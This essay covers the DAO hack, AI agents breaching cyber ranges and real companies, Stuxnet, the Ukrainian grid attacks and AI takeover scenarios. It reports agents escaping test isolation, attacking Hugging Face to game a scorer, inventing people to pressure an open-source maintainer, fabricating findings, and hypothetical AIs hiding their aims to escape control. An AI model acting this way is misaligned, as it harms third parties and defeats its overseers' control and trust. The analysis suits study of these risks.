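The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract, and its investors voted on where to put the money. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016).

An investor who wanted to leave the DAO could move their share into a new fund. The contract moved the ether first, then made a payment that could trigger code written by the investor, and only then set the investor's balance to zero. On 17 June an attacker used that payment to request the move again before the balance was reset, and repeated this many times within a single transaction. WithSecure (2016) puts the loss at 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, worth about $53 million at the time. Five days before the attack, one of the DAO's creators had written that this type of flaw did not put the DAO at risk.

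The DAO's contract had executed exactly as written. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) questioned whether the attack was a hack, because nobody had written a specification of what the contract was supposed to do. On this view, the attacker had "read the fine print better than most".

The fund's rules stopped the attacker from withdrawing the ether from the new fund for about 27 days, which gave everyone time to respond. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, announced a proposal to change the node software so that it would reject any transaction moving the money. Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) warned that this would let attackers overload the network by sending long computations that touched the DAO only at the end. Nodes would run each computation, then reject the transaction without collecting a fee. Meanwhile, friendly hackers tried to take the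 money back and partly succeeded, Fortune (2016) reported.

The developers then prepared a more drastic change, called a hard fork. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that a poll of ether holders would decide whether the main Ethereum software adopted it by default. *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*, published by Futurism, gives the result as 87% in favour. On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, the new software moved about 12 million ether from the DAO and its offshoots into a recovery contract, where investors could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85% of miners were using the new version.

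The theft is still in the ledger, although Fortune called this a full rollback. A later block contains a transfer that the old rules would have forbidden. The attacker could have simulated the theft perfectly in June without knowing what thousands of people would choose to do in July.

The fork drew serious objections. Hacking Distributed asked how a smart contract is better than a paper one if people can reverse it. Opponents of the fork kept running the old software, and their chain became Ethereum Classic. Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence holds that "code is law" and that an alleged thief's ether must be worth as much as anyone else's. It also calls the poll unrepresentative and complains that the developers left out a safeguard against replay, so a payment on one chain could be copied to the other, and some users lost money.

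On Ethereum Classic, the attacker kept the ether. About 500 nodes still ran that chain in November 2026. Despite the chain's principle that its history should not be altered, attackers who controlled most of its mining power replaced thousands of recent blocks in August 2020 and spent the same coins twice.

Victims can't count on a rescue like the DAO's. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed code that many Ethereum wallets shared, freezing more than 500,000 ether, and the community never agreed on a fork to release it. The DAO fork was practical partly because the stolen ether was still in one known place. If the attacker had been able to sell it at once, reversing the theft would have meant taking ether from people who had bought it honestly.

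Companies can sometimes intervene without changing a blockchain's rules. In August 2021, hackers took more than $610 million from Poly Network, a service for moving assets between blockchains. The company behind the dollar-linked token Tether froze about $33 million of it. Poly Network publicly asked exchanges and miners to block the rest, and the hackers returned the money over the next 15 days.

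## Network intrusions by AI agents: test ranges and real incidents

An intruder cannot download a company's network the way a thief can download a smart contract's code and every balance on the chain. The network consists of laptops, servers and accounts that staff have added over many years, and often the company itself has no complete list of them. An intruder may be able to rehearse an attack on a single program using a private copy, but can only discover the route from one machine to the next during the intrusion. Every attempt happens on the real system, where a mistake can lock an account or alert somebody, and nobody will reset the network for another try.

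### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, studies network intrusions by AI agents on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates the network of a small company. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to do this.

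In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

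Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. These attempts alone therefore don't prove that the newer Mythos was better, although it also finished a range with industrial equipment on which the older version had failed.

The range was easier to attack than many real companies. It had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and didn't penalize a model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The model could keep trying until it had used 100 million tokens. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but that the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argues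 that such tests should include active defenders.

### The arithmetic of long plans

Defenders matter so much because of how small risks add up over a long plan. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability p and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. For 32 steps at 95% each, that is

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

So an agent that hardly ever fails at any one step will still fail at the whole plan about four times in five.

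If the agent can retry each step once without penalty, it fails a step only when both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of finishing all 32 steps rises to 0.9975^32, or about 92%.

Now suppose that defenders notice half of all failures and throw the agent out when they do. The agent passes a step if the first try works, or if the first try fails unnoticed and the second works:

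0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.97375

Over 32 steps, this gives the agent about a 43% chance of finishing. Unlimited retries would raise that only to 44%, because an agent that keeps failing will soon be caught. But if defenders noticed only one failure in ten, an agent with unlimited retries would finish about 85% of the time.

All these figures assume that every try succeeds or fails independently, but in real attacks a second try often fails for the same reason as the first, which makes retries less valuable. Defenders who have noticed one odd event will also watch more closely for the next. But dependence can help the attacker too. If the success rate per step is 99% in half of all attempts and 91% in the other half, the average is still 95%, but the agent finishes 39% of the time instead of 19%.

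The results from The Last Ones don't fit the simplest version either, in which the first failure ends the attempt and every step is equally hard. In that version, finishing 3 times in 10 would imply about 96% success per step, and the failed attempts would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The model could retry, and it probably got stuck at a few hard steps instead of failing at random. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, points to another way that steps depend on each other. Models that do well on single tasks often fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or repair the effects of their own mistakes.

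Skill helps much more here than it does against chaos, even though the exponential in p^n looks rather similar. If each step has a small chance f of failing, the longest plan that succeeds 80% of the time has about 0.22/f steps, which is four steps when f is 5% and 22 when f is 1%. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can carry out a plan ten times as long. On Heninger's pinball table, by contrast, measuring ten times more precisely adds fewer than two bounces to the forecast.

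AISI estimates a similar measure, the length of security tasks (in hours of expert work) that models complete 80% of the time with a small token budget. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. In the simple model above, each doubling means the failure rate per step has halved.

### Zero Energy

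AISI next spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for ordinary business, administration and research. AISI had planted weaknesses in The Last Ones to form a route through the network, but it planted none in Zero Energy, so nobody knew in advance whether a route existed.

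On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A technical fault cut short a further GPT-6 Astra run. If a model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

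The models had to gain administrative control of the research network and received no advice on how to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

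Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was reading or responding to the alerts. AISI had also switched off one important Windows defence because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network had no employees using it, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old machines found in a real company. Some of these would have made an attack easier.

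Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Both statements can be true because many organisations have weaker technical defences than Zero Energy and nobody monitoring alerts at night.

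As a rough illustration, suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and expelling the agent in each hour it is active. The 5% is invented, and a real team's chances would vary from hour to hour. An agent that needs 42.6 hours would then finish undetected about 11% of the time, and one that needs 15.4 hours about 45% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and at that speed it would finish undetected about 76% of the time. The newer model's speed made no difference to its score on an unwatched range, but it could matter a great deal in a real company.

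### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Real attacks using AI give some idea of what difference defenders make. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using its Claude models to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

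Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the practical work, often against several targets at once. People chose the targets, decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, and approved what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The human share can still matter, because a few minutes can be enough to choose the right victim or call off an attack that is about to fail.

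Claude's errors held the campaign back. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent can test an exploit on a private copy of the software, but it may have nothing to check its conclusions against when it sorts through a stranger's files.

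The campaign ended because Anthropic noticed the pattern of activity. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. All the attacks depended on Claude, so Anthropic could see more of the campaign than any single victim could. Anthropic named none of the victims and could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so outsiders can't check how much damage the group did or whether it carried on with another model.

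### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 exploit tasks, with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they communicated with one another and reached the internet.

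OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data.

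The agents joined the attack mostly to do well in the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, but they had read in the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, which OpenAI's account treats as a main cause of the attack.

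The check the agents expected didn't exist. OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which accepted any correct answer, so hundreds of agents worked for days with "no improvement on evaluation score". The agents had the published code, but it was not an exact copy of the scorer OpenAI used. The difference was hidden state, so they were wrong about the check even though they were able to break into another company's servers.

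The agents also interfered with one another. One group complained that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. Some agents expressed doubts about whether they should be attacking a real company. OpenAI describes one that stopped for this reason, but within six minutes another agent told it to go ahead. Many agents can try many ideas at once, but when they share a target, each also changes what the others will find.

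Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts through security alerts. Its engineers first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but those models' safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the evidence. The engineers switched to a freely downloadable model on their own computers and used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that they repaired the flaws the attackers had used, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing passwords and other credentials. They found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets.

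OpenAI was much slower. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack had peaked. Some of its staff had seen early signs in May, but the people who handled a related problem in early July didn't know what those signs meant. In the meantime, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal systems and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

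Both companies' defences eventually worked, but only after the agents had got much of what they were after. The evidence about how much they got comes mainly from the two companies. METR and Redwood, which took no payment for their work, looked only at 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the break-in.

### A maintainer refuses

While OpenAI was still investigating, AISI discovered an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security test involving seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally prevent misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

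In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. In another case, a member of the public suspected that some code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. They have found no evidence of harm to anyone.

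A person who says no is a different kind of obstacle from a password, because an agent can't copy a particular maintainer to test its messages on. Once the maintainer had become suspicious, more messages from strangers could easily have made him more so. But human refusal isn't a reliable barrier, since other maintainers are busier or more trusting. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

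The incident is weak evidence about how often agents would do this elsewhere. In some runs, AISI made a mistake in the instructions that led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its permitted scope. The agents may also have thought that some of the people they were contacting were part of the test. But agents behaved the same way in other runs, where the instructions were correct.

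### Attacks since October

Criminals and spies have started using similar agents. In November 2026 Google's security researchers reported that they had seen attackers find and exploit flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed to the internet. It ran a system called exploit_agent, which compared popular web programs before and after each patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and that comments in one file were in Russian.

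Several other groups use freely available tools written for testing a company's own security. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies. Google says these tools currently "trade stealth for velocity". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that they leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed, which makes them easier to detect. Google expects them to become stealthier.

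The speed of attacks is already a problem for defenders. In August, attackers used two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, against hundreds of organisations within days after the flaws were disclosed. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that the attacker, who probably had help from AI, went from a first foothold to controlling a whole Windows network within minutes. A security team that needs an hour to look at an alert could not have prevented that, though it could still have limited what happened next.

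Governments have also begun to confirm cases. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) described the security company TrendAI's analysis of three campaigns, some autonomous and some carried out by people with help from AI. Engadget also mentions an AI-powered hack that disabled some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days, but gives no details.

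Four successes out of five doesn't mean that AI agents usually succeed. An attack that fails at the first defence looks like the routine scanning every organisation receives, so nobody is likely to investigate it and discover that an AI was responsible. Successful attacks that go undetected are also missing from the count. The Swiss figures and Google's report show that attacks by AI agents now reach real organisations with live defences, which neither of AISI's ranges could show.

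### Does feedback make forecasting unnecessary?

An intruder can do without a long forecast. It can look at one machine, find something useful there and try it on the next. Attack tools now do this automatically. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes one, CAIRN, whose agents repeatedly observe their surroundings, assess what they have learned, choose an action and carry it out. Zero Energy is the strongest evidence that this can be enough, because the models got through the network every time without a map of it or a copy to practise on.

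Chess engines deal with opponents extremely well, but a chess player has to make legal moves in full view, so the engine always knows where the pieces are. An intruder on a real network has less reliable information. The security team can disconnect a server or replace every password in the company, and the intruder may not find out until something stops working. The team can also set up fake accounts that no employee uses, so that anyone who tries one is exposed. This makes feedback less trustworthy, because the most promising discovery on the network may be a trap.

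Collecting feedback also takes time and leaves traces. An intruder who tries a stolen password on fifty machines learns a lot about the network, and the attempts show up in the logs. There was no penalty for this on AISI's ranges, but in a company it uses up the time an intruder has before somebody reacts. Hugging Face's engineers responded by rebuilding the machines and replacing the credentials, which made much of what the agents had learned over the weekend out of date.

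So feedback removes the need for long forecasts if the agent can act faster than the defenders can change the network. In the PaperCut attacks the intruder needed minutes. Hugging Face took days to expel its attackers, and OpenAI took over a week even to recognise its own agents' activity. Defenders with AI can speed up too. After Zero Energy, the NCSC mostly advised defenders to act faster, by repairing flaws within hours and practising how to isolate a compromised system. Nobody has yet published a test in which an AI agent of Astra's strength attacks a hardened network while a capable team defends it.

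Chaos plays little part in these intrusions. The timing of network traffic may be chaotic, but the intruder's commands still arrive, and none of the accounts of these incidents lists chaos as a cause of failure. The closest thing to chaos here is human attention, because whether a tired engineer opens a particular alert may depend on minor details that no intelligence could foresee.

An attacker can get around even that by choosing many targets. With a 5% chance of success against each of 30 organisations, the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. This again assumes that the attempts are independent. The spies of 2025 lost that independence by running every attack through Claude, because discovery by one company put all thirty attacks at risk. The calculation also assumes that any victim will do. An attacker who needs one particular organisation can't rely on averages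 and has to get past whoever is on duty there.

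## Stuxnet and the Ukrainian power grid: from code to physical control

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Its makers wanted to break the machinery at one particular site, the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Antivirus researchers identified the worm in 2010. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built it, though neither government has admitted this.

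A thief who drains a smart contract can rehearse the whole theft because the money is only a number in a ledger, but Stuxnet's last step physically affected centrifuges and the gas inside them.

### Two ways to break a centrifuge

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. One machine separates very little, so Iran linked 164 of them into a cascade that passed the gas from stage to stage. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes Iran's model, the IR-1, as an obsolete design that never ran reliably. Iran tolerated the breakdowns because it could build centrifuges faster than they broke.

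Small, specialised computers called industrial controllers operated the plant's valves and motors. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) explained in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, their analysis for the security company Symantec, that the worm was meant to reprogram such controllers and hide the changes from the operators.

It did this in two ways. An early version, which Symantec later obtained, closed valves on the gas lines. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says this version was apparently active by late 2007. With the exits shut, gas kept flowing in and the pressure rose. Meanwhile, the control room saw a 21-second loop of normal readings. Langner found that the code also monitored the centrifuges, probably through their vibration sensors, and stopped the attack before the gas could solidify and wreck hundreds of machines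 at once. He thinks its makers wanted to wear the rotors out early, so that the failures would look like Iran's usual equipment problems.

The version that spread from 2009 changed the rotors' speed instead. It ordered the motors up to 1,410 turns a second for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes. The stress in a rotor's wall grows with the square of its speed. According to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Iran often ran its machines at 1,007 turns a second to reduce breakage, so at full speed the attack would have multiplied the stress by

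(1,410/1,007)² ≈ 1.96

That is close to the speed at which an aluminium rotor flies apart. But the 15 minutes included the time taken to speed up, so the rotors may never have reached that speed. Slowing down is dangerous too, because the rotor passes through speeds at which it vibrates violently.

Langner calls the effect of this second attack "not deterministic". Whether a particular rotor survives depends on tiny flaws in its balance that nobody outside the plant could measure. The attackers didn't need to know which rotors would break, because the total damage is much more predictable than any single failure. Suppose each of the 984 rotors in six cascades had an independent 10% chance of breaking. About 98 would break on average, and the total would fall between roughly 80 and 117 about 95% of the time. The 10% is invented, and rotors from a batch with a shared manufacturing fault might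 break together, which would widen the range.

### Practising on real machines

Stuxnet's makers could rehearse the digital part of the attack almost perfectly. Siemens sold the controllers commercially, and anyone who owned one could load the same code and run the attack on it as often as they liked.

The attackers also had to know which equipment Natanz used and how the Iranians had set it up. Before acting, the later version of the worm checked for enough frequency converters (the power supplies that set a motor's speed) from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. Albright and colleagues report that even the international inspectors who visited the plant didn't know which converters it had. A small change to the layout would have made the valve attack useless, and Langner notes that Iran did later change the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades. No amount of intelligence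 would have revealed these details from outside the plant, so someone had to collect them. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a June 2012 New York Times report reprinted by D'Ascanio (2015), describes a program that mapped the plant's computers before anyone wrote the worm.

The behaviour of the centrifuges was harder to copy. Langner argues that the makers must have tested the code on a working IR-1 cascade filled with uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. He infers this from the code and has no record of such a test. According to the newspaper report, American officials ran "destructive testing" at several government laboratories on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered in 2003. According to an earlier New York Times story, quoted by the Israeli newspaper Globes, Israel spun virtually identical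 machines at its Dimona nuclear site. Both stories rely heavily on unnamed sources, but together with Langner's argument they make it very likely that somebody practised on real machines.

Even so, the test setup was not an exact copy of Natanz. Its centrifuges had different flaws and a different history, and the tests did not include the Iranian engineers.

### About a thousand centrifuges

Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security used inspectors' quarterly reports to estimate the damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, about 12% of the 8,692 installed at the plant in November 2009. The worst losses were in one unit, where Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades by February 2010. Officials close to the inspectors said that up to 10% of centrifuges could break in a normal year, so Stuxnet may have caused about a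 year's worth of normal breakage in a few months.

Nobody has proved that Stuxnet caused these losses. Iran's president said only that software had created problems for a limited number of centrifuges, and Albright and colleagues could not rule out a bad batch of parts. The officials quoted in the New York Times also said that just under 1,000 centrifuges were lost, but they dated the loss to the summer of 2010, after the worm had become public. The inspectors' counts are better evidence for the date.

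Iran recovered quickly from Stuxnet. Its output of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were disappearing, then held steady, although the plant needed more gas to produce the same amount. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) describes hundreds of new machines arriving to replace the broken ones. By the end of 2011, Albright and Stricker judged in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had "largely recovered", though the attack may have delayed Iran in expanding the plant and introducing better centrifuges.

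Langner's estimate of a two-year setback is hard to reconcile with the steady output, unless he is counting the growth Iran would otherwise have achieved. He adds that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have delayed Iran any longer. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock.

The makers also lost control of the worm, which spread to about 100,000 computers around the world. The New York Times' sources blame a programming error that let it escape through an engineer's laptop. Langner says this is technically impossible, because an infected controller didn't contain the part of the worm that spreads. He says contractors carried the worm to their other clients, and he thinks the makers expected and accepted this. In August 2010 Iran blocked the connection through which the worm reported back. According to Langner, the makers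 couldn't have called off the attack even before that, because the code on the controllers had no off switch.

### Six hours without power in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes this as the first publicly acknowledged cyber attack to cause a blackout. Ukraine blamed Russia for the attack.

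The attackers had entered the companies' office networks by emailing infected documents. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) dates the first emails to May 2014. The attackers stole passwords, studied the systems for six months or more, and then took over the operators' control screens and used them to open the breakers. They hit all three companies within half an hour.

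The attack on the Ukrainian grid took much less knowledge of physics than Stuxnet. Manufacturers design breakers to open reliably on command. Stuxnet's makers had to push machines outside the range their designers intended, where nobody could be sure what would happen.

The attackers also tried to slow the repairs. They erased computers and disabled the devices that carry commands to the substations. They cut the backup power in one company's buildings and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. SANS and E-ISAC have high confidence that the attackers tested these methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment, because so many steps were unlikely to have worked by luck.

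The attackers could not stop crews from driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The outages lasted one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. One company restored its substations after three hours, and NDTV reports that some 80,000 customers of another were without power for six. The damage to the computers lasted much longer. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* reports that the companies kept operating under constraints after the power was back, and the lecture notes say that full repairs took months. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the whole Ukrainian grid as low.

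A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then at the security company Dragos, later argued that the attackers had meant to do more damage by disabling the devices that protect power lines from overload, so that engineers hurrying to restore power would damage their own equipment. This part failed because the code reversed the devices' network addresses, a software error that a test on a good copy of the equipment would have caught.

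### Cooling Tower

AISI tests attacks of this kind in a range called "Cooling Tower", where an AI agent has to complete seven steps to get through a company's network and disrupt simulated industrial equipment. Claude Mythos Preview failed in April 2026, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. As with The Last Ones, ten attempts are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. Zero Energy, the harder range that OpenAI's models solved in December, had a research network as its target, not a plant.

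The equipment in Cooling Tower is software, so it never wears out and AISI can restore it after every attempt. The range therefore tests the part of Stuxnet that its makers could practise on controllers they had bought. It can't test whether an AI could learn how a real rotor behaves under stress, or what engineers would do when the rotors began to break.

### Three arguments that a takeover could begin in a computer

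Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could take over without being much cleverer than people. He estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. If those copies worked together against humanity, they would be something like a hostile nation.

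Copies of an AI could replicate, plan, hack, do research and earn money entirely by digital means. They would need that money to pay for servers. They would also need human allies, whom they might hire, deceive or persuade, and eventually a site that people couldn't switch off, with machines to defend and maintain it. Electricity alone would be a serious constraint. At one kilowatt per copy, a hundred million copies would use 100 gigawatts, the output of about a hundred large nuclear reactors. One chip can serve many copies at once, so the real figure could be far lower, but somebody would still have to supply the power.

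Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect a far more capable AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about one called Sable. Working only through computers, Sable secretly copies itself out of the company that made it, gets money online and influences people. Its next steps depend on laboratories and people's physical work. A disease that Sable designed spreads around the world, and people come to rely on AI for treatments and labour. They build it more computers and robots until it no longer needs them.

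Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would follow this path. They compare the situation to a game against Stockfish, where nobody can predict the engine's moves but everyone can predict who will win. This is a good answer to the chaos objection, because it requires predicting only the result, not each step. But an AI without hands is like a chess engine that starts with fewer pieces, and even Leela loses to strong players when it gives up enough material. Whether Sable would win depends on how large a handicap it is to start with only code, and we can't learn that from the comparison with chess.

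*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes an AI takeover that requires hardly any break-ins. In the ending where humanity dies out, AI systems inside data centres automate AI research, hide their aims, and design a successor that is loyal to them rather than to the company. The successor then advises the American government so well that officials give it more and more authority, and it reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart. Governments set aside special economic zones, where people help to build robot factories. The AI kills humanity only after years of receiving electricity, money and cooperation, when it has enough robots to manage alone.

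### Would the later steps need forecasts?

An AI would mostly need feedback to run the machinery. When people in a country use more electricity than its power stations produce, the generators slow slightly and the frequency of the current falls. Controllers detect this and raise the output within seconds, so nobody has to predict when each household will switch on a kettle. Factories and data centres are similarly built to correct small errors instead of predicting them. An AI that controlled these systems would also be able to use their existing feedback controls.

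Much the same is true of money and allies. No intelligence could foresee how a particular stranger will react to a message, but an AI can write to thousands of strangers and continue with those who answer. Karnofsky's version of a takeover consists almost entirely of steps like these, so chaos does little to rule it out. However, one of the strangers might report the AI.

A single decisive attack is different, because the attacker can't undo it and try again. The epidemics in the other two scenarios are attacks of this kind, and they can't be tested beforehand on a whole world. The attacker would need a forecast, though like the forecast of broken centrifuges, it could be a rough estimate of totals with a large margin for error. But the estimate of 98 broken rotors depended on knowing the 10% figure, and the equivalent figure for an unprecedented attack would be a guess. People would also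 change the totals by closing borders, isolating themselves and looking for treatments.

This seems like a real limit, though it is due more to ignorance than to chaos. Better data and experiments would reduce it, but as Amodei points out about biology, experiments on living things are slow. The limit matters most for Sable, which takes the risk while it still depends on people. The AI in *AI 2027* waits until it has robots, so it can survive a plan that only partly works.

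### Breaking things and keeping them running

Stuxnet and the Ukrainian attack both did damage, but neither kept control of anything for long. This gives sceptics a strong reply, because an AI, unlike the people who blacked out part of Ukraine, needs the electricity to run. If it shut down the grid that fed its data centres, it would stop when the backup generators ran out of fuel. To replace people, it would have to do their everyday work, such as mending power lines, delivering fuel and making spare parts.

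Computers need constant maintenance as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training a large AI model, records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Software restarted the work automatically in nearly every case, but it can't replace a broken chip. Only a few factories in the world make the most advanced chips, and they rely on thousands of suppliers that employ people. On this view, an AI would need years to acquire robots or willing human partners before it could do without everyone else. People could intervene throughout those years, as Ethereum's users did when they overruled the DAO's code.

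The reply works well against a sudden takeover by hacking but is weaker against a patient one, because *AI 2027* accepts the dependence and has the AI behave well until that dependence ends. Being able to switch a machine off also protects people only if they notice that they should. Natanz had engineers on site every day with physical access to every controller, yet the early version of Stuxnet was active by late 2007 and nobody publicly identified the worm until 2010.

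Customers may also not want to switch off a system they rely on, and may eventually be unable to manage without it. In Ukraine, power returned the same day because the substations still had breakers that could be closed by hand, and the companies still employed people who knew how to do it. SANS and E-ISAC warn that the same methods would work in other countries, where the consequences might be different. A power company that had cut its field crews and manual switches to save money would take much longer to restore power.
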